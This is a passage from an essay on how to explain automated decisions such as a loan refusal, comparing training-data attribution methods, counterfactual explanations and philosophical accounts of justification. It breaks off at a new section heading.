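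Koh and Liang calculate how each training example changes the model's error on the case they want to explain, so they need to know the right answer for that case. A lender never finds out whether a person it refused would have repaid, but it can measure each example's effect on that person's score instead, as in the table. For models that classify text, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) measures how far the model's confidence in its own prediction would fall if an example were missing.

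### The borrower most like her

Looking up the past borrower who most resembled the applicant would take less work, but it would turn up the borrower who helped her score the most. That is B, who had also spent two years in the job and who repaid the loan. Without B, the applicant's score would have been 0.2.

A and C each differ from the applicant by a year, so they are equally similar to her, but they affected her score in opposite directions. Similarity depends only on the facts the lender had when people applied, while influence also depends on what happened afterwards. If C had repaid 3, C would be just as similar to the applicant, but the slope would have been 1 and the lender would have approved her.

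Koh and Liang found the same mismatch in image models. They trained one model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and some of the 7s in its training data made it less confident that a new 7 was a 7. In a network that distinguished dogs from fish, a photograph of a dog was among the examples that most helped it to recognise a particular fish. Under their formula, an example has more influence if the model fits it badly, and also if few other examples limit its effect on the weights. Both conditions hold for C.

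The mismatch also depends on the type of model. Koh and Liang tested the same dog and fish pictures on a model that compares new pictures with stored ones, and found that the training images that looked least like the new picture had almost no influence. A lender using this type of model could show an applicant similar past borrowers and often be right about which of them influenced the decision, but with other types it would be guessing.

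### Four children in a hospital model

The best example of what influential cases can add is an experiment in which Koh and Liang deliberately damaged a dataset. They used the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients at more than 100 American hospitals to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had been readmitted. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 who had not been readmitted, so three of the four children left in the data had been. The model they trained on the remaining records made wrong predictions for many other children.

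They first looked for the fault in the finished model by checking the weight it gave to being a child. That weight did not stand out, since 14 of the model's 127 features had larger ones. Then they picked one of the misjudged children at random and calculated the influence of every training example on the prediction. The four children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient. The three who had been readmitted pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

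The child's parents could have learned from a mechanism-level explanation that her age had raised her predicted risk, but not that this rested on four patients. Nor would they have learned it from being told that the hospital had trained its model on 20,000 records. Influential examples can show how little evidence is behind a particular decision, and a family or a doctor could use that as a reason not to rely much on the prediction. However, the researchers planted the fault, and their model was simple, with one weight for each feature. The experiment shows that the method can find a problem of this kind, but not how often real decisions depend on so few people.

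### Following the training, or repeating it

Researchers have developed several other ways to connect an output with training examples. These methods are based on different hypothetical changes, so they can identify different people.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, a method that doesn't require removing any examples. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn treats the training set as fixed and follows the model's weights as they change during training. In the simplest kind of training, each step uses one example. The analyst credits that example with any reduction in the model's error on the case to be explained, then adds up each example's credits over the whole run. The credits of all the examples sum exactly to the total improvement on that case. Replaying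 every step takes too much computation, so in practice the analyst uses copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, she multiplies the gradient of the example's error by the gradient of the error on the case, and by the size of the training step. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the example helps with the case. This avoids inverting *H*, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that relying on a few saved copies may make the estimates less accurate.

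The lender can apply the same bookkeeping to the applicant's score. It trained the model by gradient descent from a slope of 0, and the first three steps raised the slope to 0.224 and her score to 0.45. B contributed 0.44 of that score, A contributed 0.11 and C subtracted 0.10. C had no effect on the first step, because a slope of 0 already predicts that C will repay nothing. As the slope settles, A and B together keep pushing it up by the same amount as C pushes it down, so all three totals keep growing in size. C's total becomes larger than B's at the 26th step. Which example ranks first therefore depends on how long the lender trained the model, even after the score has stopped changing noticeably.

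Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, returned to retraining. They trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, each time using a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each photograph they wanted to explain, they recorded how every network classified it and fitted a simple formula, the datamodel, that predicts the result from which training images were present. The formula gives each training image a weight, which is its estimated influence. The largest weights tended to belong to images similar to the one being explained. Because two runs on the same data can differ, a datamodel describes what a training procedure produces on average. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, later studied the influence of examples on one particular trained network.

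Park and colleagues designed TRAK to get similar results from a handful of trained networks. They first approximate the network with a much simpler model that is linear in the network's gradients. They then compress those gradients to a manageable size by random projection, which roughly preserves how they relate to one another. This lets them use known methods for logistic regression to estimate what each example contributed. In their own tests, TRAK was 100 to 1,000 times faster than computing datamodels and could be just as effective.

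Data Shapley was developed for a different problem, how to pay people fairly for their data. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) asked how to compensate each of 1,000 patients whose records had trained a model. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. A record's value is how much it improves the model when records are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. They show that, up to a constant factor, no other rule meets three conditions: a record that never makes a difference gets nothing, two records that always make the same difference get the same value, and values add up when the measure of performance is itself a sum. Real datasets have far too many possible orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou sample some at random and stop adding records once further ones barely change the model's performance.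 According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), people increasingly treat the method as a standard way to judge data quality, especially in healthcare.

The lender can divide the applicant's score of 0.71 by the same rule, if it takes the slope to be 0 when there are no records. A gets 0.73, B gets 0.94 and C gets −0.96. A's share is much larger than its effect in leave-one-out retraining, where removing A lowered the applicant's score by only 0.10. A and B have much the same effect on the model. Either of them alone gives a slope of 1, so each looks dispensable while the other is present. Garima and colleagues raise a similar objection to testing a record's influence by removing it. If a dataset contains two copies of a record, deleting one will probably change nothing, although the pair may matter a great deal.

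These methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. Li and colleagues studied a model simple enough to calculate several kinds of influence accurately, and the rankings could still differ sharply. In one comparison, they ranked the examples first by the effect of one further training step on each, and then by the effect of slightly changing each example's weight and letting the model settle fully. The two rankings were almost unrelated. A lender that tells an applicant C mattered most should therefore also tell her which change to the training it means.

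### How far the likeness to precedent goes

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes how lawyers usually argue from past cases. A party supports the outcome she wants by citing a past case that had the same outcome and shares with hers some factors favouring it. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) adds that lawyers also cite similar cases that ended differently, and that an explanation should ideally address why one outcome was reached over another.

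The applicant would have the stronger argument. She could cite B, who had spent as long in the job as she had and repaid everything. The lender would have to explain how she differed from B, and C would not help it do so, because C had spent longer in the job, which this model counts in a person's favour. The finished model gives C a score of 1.07, so it would lend to C again, but it would refuse both B and the applicant.

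C's case also differs from a legal precedent because it is an event rather than a decision. A judge gives reasons for a ruling, and later judges have to follow it or explain why it does not apply. C's default affected the slope without anyone judging that it should count against people like the applicant. The comparison works better for the program at St George's, whose labels were the gradings of human selectors. A rejected candidate there could at least have asked why the selectors had graded an earlier candidate as they did.

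In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) set out to explain models' predictions of court outcomes in terms lawyers already use. They trained several models on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, used influence functions to find the past cases that influenced each prediction, and compared these with the cases the judges treated as precedents.

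The two sets had little in common. The highest correlation was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers got it by counting every past case that concerned the same articles of the Convention and had the same outcome. For the cases that the judges had actually cited, it was never above 0.013. Judges cite so few of the available cases that even a model which ranked the cited ones near the top would score low, so this figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. The results are stronger evidence for distinguished cases, which a judge mentions to explain why the present one should end differently. The correlation for those was close to zero or slightly negative. Agreement also did not rise with accuracy. The most accurate model had an overall correlation of 0.085, and the least accurate had 0.137.

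Errors in the influence estimates may explain some of the mismatch, since these models are neural networks. But if the results are roughly right, most of the cases that shape a model's prediction are not ones a judge would rely on. Valvoda and Cotterell suggest building models that explicitly select precedents and base their predictions on them. That goes well beyond explaining a past decision, because it would change how the model decides.

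### An answer about somebody else

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "We refused you because C defaulted." She cannot do anything about C. She at least learned from the calculation that 2.8 years in the job would have been enough, and she will reach that in about ten months. She cannot explain C's default either, because she doesn't know whether C was reckless or fell ill, and the lender may be unable to tell her without exposing C's private affairs. Even if she found out and could show that the same was unlikely to happen to her, the model could not take that into account.

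She would have a good complaint if C's record were wrong, for example if C repaid 3 and a clerk entered 0. Correcting the entry would get her the loan, and no other explanation would have directed anyone to the error. Koh and Liang showed how useful this can be by mislabelling a tenth of the emails in a spam filter's training data. People who checked the most influential emails first could repair the data after looking at only a small part of it. But the applicant has no access to the files, so someone who does would have to check them.

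If the record of C's default is accurate, the fact that she would have got the loan without it in the training data does not show that the lender should have left it out. Many refused applicants would have a better chance of a loan if the lender left out some defaults, but a model trained without any defaults could not learn to predict them.

When the training set is large, there may be no single person to name. Koh and Liang found that one example can be enough in a small dataset. They took a network trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish and, for each picture it had classified correctly, tried to reverse the result by altering one training image too slightly for anyone to see. This worked for 57 per cent of the pictures, but they chose the alterations for maximum effect. Ilyas and colleagues, who only removed images, could reverse about half of the classifications in CIFAR-10 by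 removing fewer than 200 well-chosen images for each. A letter that listed 200 past borrowers would be no easier to use than one that described the whole dataset.

C's name is more useful to the lender's staff than to the applicant. An analyst who learned that one default outweighs the other two records combined would have good reason to collect more records before refusing anyone else.

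## The case for explaining only what the finished model did

The applicant can do nothing about C, but she can check the lender's calculation and wait until she has spent 2.8 years in her job. Supporters of the third view would therefore explain her refusal by what the finished model did with her data, and leave out its training. They can also appeal to probability theory, which seems to make the training data irrelevant once the model exists.

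### After training stops

On the day she applies, the lender's slope is 5/14 and her form lists two years in the job. Anyone who knows both numbers can work out that she will score 0.71, and knowing about A, B and C would not improve that prediction. Her score would be the same if the slope had come from a single past borrower with 14 years in the job who repaid 5, or if the lender had typed in 5/14 without any training.

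As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) recounts, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" for this relation in a book of 1956. Let *x* be the input, *w* the weights, *D* the training data and *y* the output. The input and weights together screen off the training data from the output if

P(*y* | *x*, *w*, *D*) = P(*y* | *x*, *w*).

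The equation means that someone who knows the input and the weights will give the output the same probability whether or not she also learns the training data. For the lender's model, both probabilities are 1 for a score of 0.71 and 0 for any other score. The equation also holds for a model that chooses its output partly at random, because the training data don't help predict the random draw.

The equation assumes that the data affect the output only through the weights. If the lender had also used A, B and C to set its cut-off, it would have to treat the cut-off as part of the finished model too. Some models, like the image model that Koh and Liang tested alongside their network, keep their training examples and compare each new case with them. Those stored examples are part of the mechanism, so an explanation of the mechanism would include them.

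The training data can still be part of the reason why the model refused her, because a cause that acts through an intermediate is still a cause. The encyclopedia's example is that unprotected sex causes AIDS only by causing HIV infection. Among people who already have HIV, those who caught it through sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it another way. The infection screens off the sex, but unprotected sex is still a more distant cause of AIDS.

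Screening off sometimes exposes a false cause. The mercury in a barometer falls before a storm, but anyone who knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the mercury. Low pressure causes both the falling mercury and the storm. Reichenbach counted an earlier event as a cause of a later one if it makes the later one more probable and nothing that happened before the earlier event, or at the same time, screens it off. The lender's slope came after the three records, so it cannot disqualify them as causes. Retraining supports the same conclusion, since the applicant would have got the loan without C, whereas tampering with a barometer cannot prevent a storm.

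If we dismissed the training data because the slope screens off C, we would also have to dismiss the calculation that produced her score. A score of 0.71 leads to a refusal whatever years and slope produced it, so the score screens off her two years in the same way. We could then tell her only that her score was below 1.

The argument does show that a mechanism-level explanation is enough to derive the output. The records affect her score only through the slope, so if the lender deleted C's file today without retraining, it would still refuse her. An auditor with the model and her form could confirm the result without seeing any past borrower's record. A further question is whether the events that gave a model its disposition also explain one particular output. The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering causes and structuring causes bears on this question.

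### From 2 years to 2.8

The best-known argument for explaining only the finished model is about what people can do with an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose that organisations tell people which change in their data would have altered the result. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells him he would have been offered the loan if his income had been £45,000. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they think people can do all of this without knowing the model's internal logic. Their counterfactual explanations are still mechanism-level, because they describe how the finished model's output depends on its input.

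The method of finding them is training turned around. In training, the lender keeps the data fixed and searches for the best weights. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and searches for a new input *x*′ that makes this total as small as possible:

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the new input, *y*′ is the output the applicant wanted, and *d* measures how far the new input is from her real one. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The lender raises *λ* until the result is close enough to the target. With *y*′ set to 1 and distance measured in years, a *λ* of 10 gives 2.41 years, 100 gives 2.76, and 1,000 gives 2.80.

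The choice of *d* makes no difference to the answer when there is only one fact about each person, but it matters a great deal when there are several. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then asked what each student would have needed for an average prediction. When they used plain squared distance, the answer for one Black student included raising an earlier grade average from 3.3 to 5.3, well outside the expected range. When they scaled each change by how much that fact usually varies, the student needed to be white and to have an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28.

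The second answer is evidence that the prediction depended on race, and the student could get it without understanding any of the 941 weights. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) similarly argues from a theory of causation that counterfactual explanations can identify real causes of a model's output among its inputs, but do not reliably identify all of them.

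If the refused applicant has really been in her job for three years, she will see that the figure of 2.8 years is wrong and can ask the lender to correct it. Knowing which entry to check helps more when an organisation holds a lot of data about her, since Wachter and colleagues point out that she might otherwise have to check tens of thousands of items. If the figure is right, she can wait and apply again. American lenders must already give reasons for refusing credit, and these help applicants in much the same way.

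The advice fails if the explanation omits one of several obstacles. A lender with a second rule about income might truthfully tell an applicant that she needs more time in her job, then refuse her again because she earns too little. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested 20 language models that explained refusals under seven systems of rules. Their explanations were less useful to act on when there were more independent reasons for refusal, even when the reasons they cited were true. The paper recommends building explanations from the decision rule and testing whether acting on them works. That supports the third view, but the results probably overstate how often the advice would work. The researchers gave credit for any successful change to the facts cited, including changes the explanation never suggested.

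Advice also goes out of date when the lender retrains the model. Suppose a fourth borrower, with three years in the job, repays nothing while the applicant waits. The slope falls to 5/23, or about 0.217, and she now needs 4.6 years. When she returns with 2.8 years, she scores 0.61, lower than her first score. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could keep using the old model for her, or promise her the loan if she meets the stated condition within a set time. Otherwise, whether the advice still holds depends on the training records, which the advice doesn't mention.

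### Advice that takes the rule for granted

Even a lender that keeps its promise may be giving the wrong kind of help. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) defines recourse, the technical term for such advice, as getting a better prediction "from a fixed machine learning model", so any change has to come from the applicant. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, observe that people who give or follow this advice assume that the decision was unproblematic. Someone who contests a decision assumes that something was wrong with it.

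She also needs different facts. Useful advice concerns things she can change, such as her savings, whereas a complaint of discrimination concerns things she mostly can't, such as her race or age. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant called Kenji whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. An employer that reports only the smallest change will tell him about the experience. He may then spend a year gaining it and never learn that he had grounds for a complaint. An employer could even choose its counterfactuals to keep him from finding out, which Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call "explanation hacking".

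More information about the finished model would remove part of the problem. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) proposes giving people, on request, explanations suited to auditing the model as well as advice. Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the field. They limit the questions because someone with unrestricted access might reconstruct the model or infer private information. But people may need to test combinations of suspect facts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts. For example, an employer's model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, yet accept a white man with the same record.

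These remedies examine only the finished model, but some grounds for complaint lie outside it. The lender's applicant could ask about every possible number of years without finding out about C. A patient could likewise try many changes to her insurance claims without learning that the health score's label was cost. Huang and Grote treat the choice of label as part of justifying the model's use for everyone, and they hold developers and the organisations that use the model responsible for that justification. This division of responsibility is sensible, but accepting it means conceding that an account of one output can't address every ground for complaint.

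### Beliefs and goals

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an account in terms of something like beliefs and goals is often enough to judge a decision. If a council bans tall buildings, people want to know that it believed the ban would protect local recreation and that it wanted to protect it. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks a machine that does a human official's job should normally meet the same standard, especially since neural networks and human brains are both too complex for anyone to follow step by step.

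Zerilli borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli does not claim that models literally hold beliefs. He accepts the description if it is brief and lets people predict the model's outputs. For a tool that scores prisoners seeking parole, the "beliefs" are the facts entered about the prisoner and the generalisations the tool acquired in training. Its goal is to give scores that match the likelihood of reoffending. In his simplified example, one generalisation is that people over 21 whose offences score above 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high-risk, and everyone else is low-risk. Anyone who knows this can predict that the tool will give a low-risk rating to a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence scored 7.

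Knowing one such belief may also be enough to challenge a decision. If a prisoner learned that the tool associated his Hispanic heritage and his brother's conviction for union picketing with high criminality, he could contest his score without knowing where the association came from. Rejected candidates at St George's could have contested their rejections in the same way.

Zerilli would still give a deeper account when the short one fails to predict the model's behaviour, when engineers need to repair or improve the model, when the system is so simple that its output hardly amounts to a decision, or when the model relies on a correlation that nobody can make sense of. He calls these deeper accounts "design-level", using "design" in Dennett's sense, in which the design of a chainsaw is the arrangement of its moving parts. His design-level account of a network describes its inner workings,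 so it is a mechanism-level account in the terms used for the lender.

Zerilli's scheme splits up explanations by training. It treats the objective as the model's goal and the generalisations that the model drew from its data as beliefs. It mostly omits the data themselves, except when a belief is baffling. His example is the link between asthma and surviving pneumonia, which makes sense only to a reviewer who knows how hospitals had treated the patients in the records.

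This exception may cover more cases than he suggests. He says his explanations suffice for someone who knows the field well enough to judge the belief. For instance, he thinks anyone told that a model relied on snow to recognise wolves has all she needs to dismiss its reasoning. But Selbst and Barocas found that people readily invent a reason why the snow should count. And hardly anyone knows independently how much a year in a job should add to a predicted repayment. If a human loan officer insisted that it added 357, her manager would ask what she based this on, and would be alarmed to learn that it was three borrowers. So the comparison with human officials also supports asking about the training data whenever a belief is in doubt.

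Explaining a model by its goal can also mislead. Someone who described the health score as an attempt to find the sickest patients would have given a brief and plausible but false account. To state the goal correctly, she would have needed to know which label the model was trained to predict.

### Refused rather than what?

Much of this disagreement disappears once the applicant's question specifies which alternative the decision is being compared with. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, starts with the question of why Adam ate the apple. Someone who wonders why Adam ate it, rather than someone else, may be satisfied to hear that nobody else was there. Someone who wonders why he ate the apple, rather than something else, needs a different answer, perhaps that there was also pie but Adam is watching his diet.

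Most writers on counterfactual explanations keep the model fixed and contrast a person's input with other inputs. Räz argues that we can also contrast the model with other models, or the data with other data. The lender's applicant could ask at least three questions of this kind.

| What stays the same | What may differ | What would have got her the loan |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model | Her years in the job | 2.8 years or more |
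| Her two years and the method of training | The past borrowers | Leaving out C |
| Her two years and the past borrowers | The form of the model | A line free to start at any height |

A mechanism-level explanation answers the first question, and design-level explanations answer the others. These answers are compatible. The screening-off equation applies to the first question, since it takes the weights as given and so cannot explain why they have their values. Baron's "full causal understanding" of an output is limited in the same way, because the only causes he includes are the model's inputs.

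Räz accepts that a narrow contrast can be just what someone wants, for example when they are looking for the least effort that would change the result. But he objects that the things it excludes may be "exactly those that need to be explained", such as the choice of one model over another. He also argues that people who care only about their own result may need facts about training to understand it.

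The lender also cannot avoid choosing a contrast by telling the applicant everything. A full history of one output would include the model, the training process, the data and the origins of each, which Räz thinks is more than anyone could take in. An applicant who asks only why the lender refused her has not picked a contrast, so the lender will pick one for her. If it replies only that she needed 2.8 years in her job, it treats its own records and methods as settled and her time in the job as the only thing that could have been different.

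## The case that no causal history can justify a decision

The refused applicant could learn everything covered so far and still not know whether the lender was right to refuse her. She may accept that her score was 0.71, that the lender trained its model to predict repayment, and that she would have got the loan without C. These facts explain why the lender refused her, but they do not by themselves justify the refusal. On the fourth view, the lender owes her a justification, and more detail about causes will not provide one.

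In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) imagine a judge who decides whether to grant bail by flipping a coin and freely says so. The defendant then has a true and complete account of how she made the decision, but she has still wronged him, and all he gains from the account is knowing what to complain about.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, separates causes, motives and justifying reasons. If Aruna fails to collect her friend from the airport because she is ill, her illness is a cause of the failure but not a motive she acted on. A motive can also be a bad reason, as when a selector marks someone down out of prejudice. A normative explanation gives the reasons that count in favour of an action. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, complain that current methods of explaining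 AI systems concentrate on description rather than normative explanation.

### What the lender would have to tell her

Vredenburgh starts from what people need to look after their interests in institutions they can't avoid. They need to be able to have a say in the rules, get mistakes and unfairness corrected, and know enough to plan around the rules. She calls these abilities informed self-advocacy. In one of her examples, Washington, D.C., introduced a model to evaluate its teachers and used the results in deciding whom to dismiss. The dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

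She doesn't ask for a personal account of every decision, because the burden a right imposes has to be one that everyone could reasonably accept. Decision-makers would instead owe people an outline of the rule, with the main reasons why it is appropriate, and an account of what people can generally do to satisfy it. That account depends on what causes the outcomes the rule is about, such as what tends to make people repay a loan, and "not the causal history of a particular decision".

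The invented lender could not get that second account from its training data. Its model rewards long service, but three records don't show that staying in a job makes anyone more likely to repay. Someone would have to study borrowers to find out, and Vredenburgh accepts that causal explanations of this kind require social science.

Vredenburgh argues for giving reasons as well as rules because outsiders often can't tell whether a fact is relevant. Kyle Behm applied for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. The employers had used personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal agency that handles it. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family. Someone who learns that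 an employer rejected her over her credit score probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether the score is a good sign.

The training objective can be part of a normative explanation of this kind. An employer that relies on a score has to say what the score predicts and why that matters for the job, so it must defend the choice of label. Individual training examples seem harder to include. Knowing which earlier candidates had shaped the test would not have given Behm better grounds for judging it.

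An outline of a complicated model may be too rough to help anyone, or too technical for most people to use. Vredenburgh proposes free expert help, like the caseworkers who guide people through welfare systems. An adviser who had met many people like Behm might also notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. Vredenburgh thinks a general description is often enough to correct individual mistakes. For example, an Australian program looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. After campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could see why their debt notices were wrong.

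### Duties that come before any explanation

Grant and colleagues doubt that a duty to explain is enough to support the whole argument. American employers, for example, have no legal duty to explain the logic of their hiring decisions, and arguably no moral duty either. But a decision-maker also has duties about how it decides, whether or not it explains the decision. It must use a procedure that responds properly to the moral claims people have on how it treats them. Grant and colleagues call this due consideration.

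Giving evidence due consideration requires more than being accurate on average. Suppose a defendant has a long criminal record, and COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, gives him a high score. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his past crimes and that surgeons have since removed it. COMPAS cannot take this testimony into account. A judge who simply followed the score would wrong him, even if the tool made fewer mistakes than judges over a thousand cases. Due consideration also requires the decision-maker to set some evidence aside. An employer should not count a candidate's race against her, even if past discrimination made race a predictor of job performance.

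The argument also applies to what the decision-maker does once it knows the facts. For instance, an employer that has promised a new post to an employee must give that promise weight, but a model might leave it out.

Grant and colleagues use facts about training as grounds for suspicion. A résumé-screening tool learned to favour applicants called Jared, presumably because the company that supplied the data had once had a star employee of that name. Other facts about a person in the training data can also reveal race or sex, and a flexible model will use those facts if they improve its predictions. If nobody can work out which rules the model follows, the employer cannot tell whether it has used them, and so has a reason to choose a model it can inspect. On this account, facts about training bear mainly on whether to use the model at all, and the decision-maker needs them most.

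However, a rule's origin doesn't make it wrong. In another of their examples, an employer awards pay rises using a program that a former employee wrote. The employer doesn't know that the program adds points for being a man. The employer should stop using the program because of that rule, and would have the same duty if the rule had come from training.

Under Grant and colleagues' last duty, how a decision is reached matters in itself. They imagine a court that replaces each juror with a computer model that would reach the same verdict by the same rules of reasoning. They think this would still wrong the defendant, because some decisions call for a person who weighs his claims and takes responsibility for the result. Readers who care only about correct verdicts may not share this intuition, and Grant and colleagues allow that the system's benefits could outweigh the objection. If they are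 right, though, some decisions cannot be justified without the right kind of history. That history would still not be enough to justify a decision, since a careful jury can convict an innocent person.

### Whether anyone has a right to it

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on the idea that public power needs reasons citizens can share, and a right to an explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the good it is meant to protect. They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for similar decisions in scientific and social policy.

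They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. The best-documented failures partly support this view. Two lecturers exposed the admissions program at St George's, and researchers with access to patients' records found the fault in the health score. Neither discovery came from explaining a decision to the person it concerned. But Behm's complaint began with a fact about his own result, which he learned only by luck. Such cases are also hard to count, because someone who never gets an explanation may never learn that hers was one of them.

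This scepticism is compatible with much of the fourth view. A lender could have a duty to make only justified decisions but no duty to explain them to each applicant. Regulators could check the lender's reasons on applicants' behalf, although applicants would then have to trust the regulators.

### When an origin discredits a result

A defender of the lender might go further and say that the model's history is irrelevant to whether its scores deserve trust. Judging a claim true or false merely by its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he pictured a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the structure, but the idea held up when chemists tested it. Reichenbach, who gave screening off its name, also distinguished the context of discovery, where someone arrives at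 a claim, from the context of justification, where people assess it.

Learning where a belief came from can still remove the reason to hold it. Someone who believes that her train leaves at noon may discover that she read an old timetable. The train may well leave at noon, but she no longer has grounds for thinking so. Philosophers call this kind of argument debunking, and Guy Kahane set out its general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). If the process that explains why someone holds a belief does not track the truth of the matter, the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true. The argument fails if the believer has other good evidence. Roger White, in *You just believe that because…* (2010), was sceptical of many such arguments and asked what a causal story adds to ordinary reasons for doubt.

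The lender's slope meets Kahane's condition. Its staff may believe that long service is a sign of a good borrower, because the model rewards it. But a line forced through zero would have sloped upwards whether or not long-serving borrowers were better at repaying, so the slope gives the staff no reason to believe this.

The condition should be that scores tend to be higher for people who repay more. A stricter version, requiring that the applicant's own score depend on whether she will repay, would discredit nearly every model. Her score depends only on her years in the job, so it would have been 0.71 whether or not she was going to repay. A useful model can meet the looser condition and still be wrong about whether she will repay.

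A model trained on biased past decisions often gets only some of its own decisions wrong. Suppose an employer trains a model on the grades its interviewers gave to past candidates, and the interviewers marked every woman two points below what her ability deserved. The model reproduces their grading exactly, and the employer hires anyone who scores 6 or more. One woman scores 5 and another scores 3. With fair grading they would have scored 7 and 5, so the first should have got the job and the second would still have been rejected. Both can complain that the employer marked them down for being women, but the bias changed the result only for the first.

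An analyst who inspected this model might find the two-point deduction, but she couldn't tell from the weights whether it reflected prejudice or a real difference in ability. To find out, she would need to know how the interviewers had graded people, or have an independent measure of ability. She would rarely know the exact size of the bias. If she knew only that the interviewers had been unfair to women, the employer would have to reconsider both candidates on other evidence.

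The employer could also test the model without examining its history by comparing people's scores with how well they later did the job. A good result would be a reason to trust the model despite its origin. But the test has to compare the scores with what they are supposed to measure. A health score trained on spending could predict spending accurately and still fail to identify the sickest patients. The employer's test would have a similar problem if its ratings of job performance reflected the same prejudice.

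The past can matter morally even when a prediction is accurate. Grant and colleagues cite Deborah Hellman's argument that we have a duty not to compound injustice by basing decisions on facts about people that past injustice has caused. A lender might correctly predict that an applicant is likely to default because earlier discrimination left her family without savings. On Hellman's argument, the cause of her poverty is a reason not to base the decision on it. Amia Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), similarly asks not only whether a history undermines a belief but also what effects our ways of representing the world have on it. At St George's, the program's history showed that it was continuing the selectors' habits of exclusion.

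### The rule and the case

Even if a model is accurate and fair, that justifies only the lender's use of it. John Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying an action that falls under it. A son who asks why a certain man went to jail yesterday should hear that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put others in jail at all, the answer is that this protects the public. The judge considers what the man did, while the legislator considers what the practice will achieve. Telling the man that jail protects the public would not establish that he robbed the bank.

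Like the legislator's reasons, the lender's objective bears on whether to have the rule. If predicting repayment keeps losses down and loans cheap, that supports a rule based on predicted repayment, but it doesn't settle whether the lender applied the rule correctly to this applicant. If she has really spent three years in her job, refusing her is a mistake however good the rule is. And if the rule is indefensible, applying it correctly doesn't justify refusing her.

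Rawls also described two views of rules. On the first, a rule summarises what people have found best in past cases, and anyone may ask whether the present case is an exception. On the second, rules define a practice. A batter in baseball can't ask for a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best this time, because the number of strikes is part of the game.

A trained model resembles a rule of the first sort, since its weights summarise past cases. That origin doesn't make its output decisive in a new case. The defendant whose tumour the surgeons removed can reasonably ask the judge to consider more than his score. Organisations often turn such a summary into a fixed practice by adding a cut-off and refusing to hear exceptions. They may have good reasons, such as consistency or cost, but then they have to defend the practice as a whole, including its effects on people they misjudge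 by following it.

That defence may be owed to the public rather than to each applicant. Strandburg (2019) notes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that discussion has focused mainly on explanations to decision subjects. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that governments should justify whole decision systems by standards that citizens have set politically. Pamuk also worries that advice to individuals can increase the state's power, because parents who want to keep their child will do almost anything a child-protection system recommends, whether or not it makes sense to them. A public justification would let citizens challenge the system's terms instead of adapting to them, but each parent would still need to know whether the officials had her facts right.

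### Grades from other pupils' results

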